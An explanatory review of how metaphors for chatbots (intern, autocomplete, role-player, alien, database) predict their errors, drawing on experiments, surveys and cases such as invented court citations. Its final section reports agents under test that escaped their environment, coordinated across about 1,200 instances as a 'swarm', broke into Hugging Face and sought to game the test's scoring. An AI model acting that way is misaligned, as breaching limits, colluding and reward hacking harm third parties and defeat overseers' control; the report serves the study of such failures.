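This is 50% whether *a* is 0.64 or 0.57. To do better, people have to reject a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Participants overall rejected a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers, agreeing with Theta on 70.7% of the questions it got right and 79.7% of those it got wrong. These figures imply that they answered only about 45% of the questions correctly, a little worse than guessing. The researchers had chosen questions that most people couldn't answer from memory, and some of the right answers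 are surprising, so participants may have found the wrong answers more plausible.

Outside the experiment, contradictory answers may be wrong more often than consistent ones. If so, paying attention to contradictions would help people catch some errors, but invented sources usually don't produce contradictions. Theta's consistent wrong response about water gave figures of about 90% for skin and 10% for the lungs, and nothing in the text revealed the mistake. The machine group agreed with consistent responses at least as often as the other groups did, so there is no sign that the video protected people against this kind of confabulation.

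The narrator of the machine video never mentions invented facts or sources, so viewers would have had to infer that a system trained to predict likely words can produce a likely falsehood. Gentner and Gentner's students had a similar problem with the reservoir analogy. The study therefore tests whether people work out what errors to expect from a description of the mechanism, and leaves open whether they would catch more errors if someone explained the autocomplete metaphor and its implications together.

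### Human-like words and caring motives

Critics of anthropomorphism often object to particular words, such as "think" and "decide". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change readers' opinions. They edited published articles about language models or recommendation systems (software that suggests products and videos) into two versions. For example, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

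Participants answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. When the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect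 on the remaining measure, which was whether AI will match human teachers.

The experiment may have found no effect because one reading session is too short to change anyone's mind. To check this, the researchers gave 97 of the 815 participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of over 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, but that result is harder to interpret because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. So opinions can change within a session, and the content of a text seems to matter more than whether its verbs are human-like. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Nanna Inie and colleagues in which human-like wording didn't affect trust in an AI system.

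None of this shows whether human-like wording affects how people predict or catch errors. Someone might have the same opinion of safety testing after reading either version but still be more likely to believe an invented citation from a system described as "thinking". The result suggests that replacing a few verbs is a weak way to change what people believe about AI. Using a metaphor to describe where a chatbot fails would change the content of the description, which is closer to what the articles about risk did.

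In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) had all participants talk to the same chatbot, but told some that it had caring motives, some that it had manipulative motives and others that it had none. People who believed it had caring motives rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better-performing. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated model.

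The description may have changed the conversations themselves, so higher ratings for the same system don't prove that it made people misjudge the chatbot. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of a feedback loop in which the user and the chatbot reinforce what the user already believes. Someone who expects a caring chatbot may write to it more warmly and receive warmer replies, which fits the role-player metaphor. The ratings don't show whether people who expected manipulation caught more false statements, or whether they also rejected more true ones.

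### Why the results differ

The table compares each description with the closest of the four metaphors.

| Description | Closest metaphor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan | Intern | Human features, but no inexperience or eagerness to please |
| Black box | Alien, in the broad reading | No mind, and apparently no mention of AI |
| Machine video | Autocomplete | Explains the mechanism but not the likely errors |
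| Tool video | None | Gives tips that would also suit an intern's manager, but describes no one |
| Companion video | Role-player | Mentions that a companion can adopt a personality, but presents its care as real |
| Human-like wording | None | Changes the verbs but makes no claim about errors |
| Caring or manipulative motives | Role-player | Gives the system a fixed aim that doesn't depend on the conversation |

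The experiments probably disagree partly because they changed the descriptions by different amounts. Dreyfuss and Raux varied the AI's name, its appearance, the grammar of the instructions and apparently whether participants knew it was an AI. Hou and colleagues varied only the wording of articles that were openly about AI. The larger effect in the first experiment is therefore unsurprising, but it is hard to tell which change caused it.

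In these experiments, people's ratings of a chatbot's mind or trustworthiness changed fairly easily, but their use of its answers changed less. The second study by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence for this, because the same people rated the chatbot and used its answers. A description that changes how people talk about a chatbot may therefore do little to change which answers they accept.

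Participants in the two experiments on behaviour also faced very different decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants could compare the AI with a person on two clearly marked kinds of problem, and they learned the result of every choice. Chen and colleagues' participants had eight unrelated questions, no running score and little relevant knowledge. They couldn't have used even a perfect understanding of next-word prediction to work out how much water is in a lung.

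The description seems to matter less once people get feedback. Before the 60 choices, the Morgan group's estimate of the AI's success rate was 14 points higher than the black-box group's on easy problems and 16 points higher on hard ones. Afterwards, the differences were 10 and 5 points. More of the difference remained on easy problems, perhaps because the black-box group tried the AI on fewer of them and had less chance to see that they had underestimated it. Low expectations can therefore last longer than high ones, because people stop collecting the evidence that would correct them.

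Chen and colleagues found a similar effect of experience. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already answered the eight questions with Theta rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for those who hadn't (p = 0.042). A metaphor may therefore matter most to new users and to experienced users trying an unfamiliar kind of task.

A direct test of the four metaphors would give each group of participants one metaphor and the errors it implies, then ask them to accept or reject real answers to tasks such as the six used here. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as Chen and colleagues did, would help because someone who rejects every answer would score 50%. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 judgments per group, or just under 200 people judging eight answers each, if each person's judgments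 are independent of one another. With a fifth group that receives no description, the experiment would need about 1,000 participants.

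## Surveys of users' metaphors and errors seen in use

People have some idea of how a chatbot works even if no one has described it to them. Surveys show which ideas are common, and so which ones a new metaphor would have to replace.

### The metaphors people choose

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete a sentence that began "AI is like". The monthly samples matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers sorted most of the 11,790 valid answers into 20 groups of metaphors.

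The most common answers compared AI to a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). The assistant metaphor is similar to the intern metaphor. None of the 20 groups of answers was about an alien, an actor or autocomplete, although one participant described a computer that predicts the next word and understands nothing. Those three metaphors would therefore be new to most people.

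Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology they first associate with AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. The question was about AI in general, so some people may not have had chatbots in mind.

Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if a language model gave "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" as the subject of the sentence. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer, a search engine or a mirror. The metaphors also came to suggest more warmth but slightly less competence. Different people answered each month, so the survey can't show whether using chatbots changed anyone's mind.

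The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) reported in March that 49% of US users of language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. An assistant usually knows less than the person in charge, so these users may find Mollick's highly recommended coworker a more convincing metaphor than his intern. They also have less reason to check a chatbot's work.

### The database as a fifth metaphor

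Few people compare AI to a search engine unprompted, but many more choose a similar idea from a list. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes the full dataset and reports their answers. The table's last column lists the errors each belief would lead someone to expect.

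| What people think the system does | Share | Errors they should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Missing or outdated answers |
| Guesses which words should come next | 28% | Plausible falsehoods |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Replies that don't fit the question |
| Passes the question to a human writer | 6% | Slow replies and ordinary human mistakes |

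Regular users did no better: 44% of them chose the database and 27% chose next-word prediction. Only about half of all respondents knew that AI systems can make things up, and the figure was slightly lower for users (49%) than for non-users (52%). Using a chatbot may therefore do little to correct the database metaphor, although the poll didn't follow anyone over time.

The database answer is partly right for a chatbot that can search the web. But the model still generates its answer from the pages the search returns, and it can misstate their contents.

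Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database will expect it to find a source or report that there isn't one, to give the same answer every time it is asked the same question, and to keep a right answer when a user objects. These expectations are wrong for a system that samples its words and treats the objection as more text to continue. The four main metaphors all predict a high risk of invented sources, so any of them should predict citation errors better than the database metaphor does.

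*Where Information Comes From*, a report by CNTI, a research group that studies news and technology, draws on interviews with people who use chatbots at least once a week. The interviews show how the database metaphor can affect whether people check answers. One interviewee in India called chatbots "nothing but a library". Many interviewees in India and the US treated links as proof that an answer was accurate, and few opened them every time. They also spoke of chatbots "reading" and "thinking", and often assumed that a chatbot had understood the pages it cited. A person can therefore think of a chatbot as both a library and a reader, and each idea makes a citation seem more reliable.

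The interviewees mostly checked answers that contradicted what they already believed or that concerned something important. An invented source that supported the user's opinion would often go unchecked. They most commonly checked by comparing two chatbots' answers, which is less reliable than it seems because models often make the same mistakes. CNTI chose its interviewees for variety, so the interviews don't show how common these habits are.

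### Attributed intelligence and trust

*How do people think AI works?* suggests that the database metaphor makes people trust chatbots too much, but the poll didn't measure trust. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared what 410 US adults believed about ChatGPT's mind with how often they took its advice. Participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier.

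When the advice disagreed with their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time. They took the advice more often if they attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT, and slightly less often if they attributed more emotions to it.

Good experiences with ChatGPT could lead people both to believe it is intelligent and to take its advice, so this correlation doesn't show that the belief makes them take the advice. Any such experiences probably came before the study, because the half of participants who rated ChatGPT's mind before the population task gave similar ratings to the half who rated it afterwards.

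The study also can't show whether attributing intelligence helps people catch errors. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants' first answers were right 62.7%. With only two options, either the participant or the advice had to be right whenever they disagreed. These figures therefore imply that the advice was right in about half of the disagreements, so always switching to it would have worked about as well as never switching. Participants' final accuracy was 63.1%, so they switched to a wrong answer almost as often as to a right one.

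Participants who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they were slightly less likely to take it (r = −0.10). Asking people how much they trust a chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use its answers.

### How much one error can show

People often defend a metaphor with a famous mistake. A mistake supports one metaphor over another only if it was more likely under the first. In the language of probability,

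new odds = old odds × P(evidence | metaphor A) / P(evidence | metaphor B).

Suppose metaphor A implies that a chatbot fails a certain task 10% of the time, and metaphor B implies 1%. If 1,000 people each try the task once and anyone who sees a failure posts it online, the chance of at least one such post is over 99.99% even under B. Seeing a failure posted is therefore almost equally likely under either metaphor and gives no reason to prefer A. If a researcher instead runs the task 100 times and reports ten failures, that result is about 1.9 million times more likely under A than under B.

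People are also more likely to share a chatbot's error if it is funny, such as failing at something a child can do, than if it is a wrong answer to a hard tax question. Widely shared errors will therefore make chatbots look more alien than they are.

Another problem is that people can make a flexible metaphor fit almost any error afterwards. A forecast deserves credit only if it was made before the error and specifies the kind of task, and preferably the form of the mistake. The forecasts for the six tasks don't meet this standard, because invented sources and miscounted letters were already well known.

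### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024 many users noticed that chatbots miscounted the Rs in "strawberry", often answering two instead of three. Of the four metaphors, autocomplete arguably came closest to predicting this. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 counted more accurately when the right answer was a number that people often write. Their finding suggested that counting would be unreliable, but it didn't predict this particular mistake, because two and three are both common numbers.

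Every metaphor could explain, after the fact, why a chatbot said "strawberry" has two Rs. An intern in a hurry might notice the double R and forget the first one. Autocomplete might repeat the usual answer to a different question, whether "berry" has one R or two. A role-player might be portraying a confident assistant who answers without checking. An alien might find spelling harder than calculus. These explanations imply errors on different words. The autocomplete explanation, for example, predicts more errors on words whose double letter people often ask about, and researchers could test that on a long list of words.

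The leading models of 2026 probably make this mistake much less often. A typical one can count hundreds of repeated symbols, as described earlier, and a system that writes out intermediate steps can spell the word before counting. However, finding one letter in a word is a slightly different task from counting repeated symbols, and no known study measures how often these models miscount letters in ordinary words. Asking about "strawberry" is no longer a good test, because many discussions of the mistake now include the correct answer.

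If current models do count letters reliably, the intern metaphor's low rating is now more accurate than autocomplete's high one. The reverse was true in 2024, so a metaphor's score on this task depends on when someone tests it.

### Invented court cases

In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a document in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. One of the lawyers told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. He had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

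This is the best example of the harm the database metaphor can do. A search engine may return an irrelevant case, but it doesn't normally invent one. The lawyer's follow-up question would have seemed less useful under any of the four main metaphors. An intern who wants to please might defend the invented case, and autocomplete might continue the conversation with a plausible "yes". A role-player would stay in character as a knowledgeable assistant, and an alien might not share the lawyer's idea of what makes a case real.

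None of this means that the four metaphors predicted the error. Bender and colleagues warned in 2021 that readers would find meaning in fluent text produced without any. Their warning covers the case in general terms but does not mention court decisions. Mollick's students had already seen invented citations by the time he proposed the intern metaphor in May 2023, so he was describing a known fault, though such a description can still help later users.

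The autocomplete metaphor comes closest to a real forecast, because someone who knew only the training objective could have concluded that a model would learn the form of a citation before it learned obscure cases. By the same reasoning, a model should make fewer errors about famous cases than about obscure ones, which is more useful for a lawyer to know than a general warning.

Invented citations may also be noticed more often in court than elsewhere, because judges and opposing lawyers look them up. The references in a student's essay or a company's internal report may go unchecked. A collection of court cases therefore shows that invented citations occur in legal work, but it doesn't show that chatbots invent legal sources more often than other kinds.

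### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models working as agents, which carry out long tasks by using software. Some of them got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

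Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR judged in August that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. On the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called attempts to look up solutions "a primary driver".

OpenAI's account also contains evidence for METR's view. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, and many kept working. Someone who knew about this belief and thought the agents wanted a passing score would have expected that, while someone who thought they only wanted the answer would have expected them to stop.

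Dennett's intentional stance allows this kind of prediction, but it requires knowing the agents' aims and beliefs. Investigators inferred these afterwards from what the agents had written while working. METR had to use AI agents that it describes as often unreliable to analyse much of the material, so its judgement about motive is uncertain.

The intern and alien metaphors both predict that an agent might overstep on a long job, but partly for the wrong reason, that nobody had explained the limits. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. An intern's eagerness to please is a better explanation, because it would be a reason to cross a known limit. But most interns would also worry about losing their job or being arrested, and would eventually tell their manager they were stuck.

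The agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An impossible task is probably riskier than a hard one, because a persistent system will keep looking for another way to pass. Ranking tasks by how hard humans find them could help predict some of this risk, but not a break-in at another company.

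The role-player metaphor could explain how the attack spread. Agents adopted goals from one another's messages, and some began to describe themselves as a "swarm". Under this metaphor, new text can change the character a model is playing, so messages from a group of determined hackers might produce another determined hacker. The autocomplete metaphor could also explain the spread, because the messages could have made similar text more likely. But neither explanation was a published forecast of the attack, and if an agent had ignored the messages, the role-player metaphor could have explained that equally well by saying it was playing a different character.

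One of the investigators titled her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence "The Hugging Face attack surprised me". Her surprise suggests that the common metaphors hadn't made the attack obvious even to someone who studies these risks, though others may have foreseen it.

OpenAI describes the agents' cheating as reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward. Researchers had seen this about a decade earlier, when an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. That example supports a general forecast that agents will exploit how people score them, although it is not evidence about hundreds of agents working together. The forecast comes from experience with training by reward, which none of the four metaphors describes.

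The models' recent behaviour was an even more specific warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. According to OpenAI's own timeline, in May agents had tried to contact one another and reached the internet without permission. Anyone who knew this in June could have predicted further unauthorised access without choosing a metaphor for the agents.
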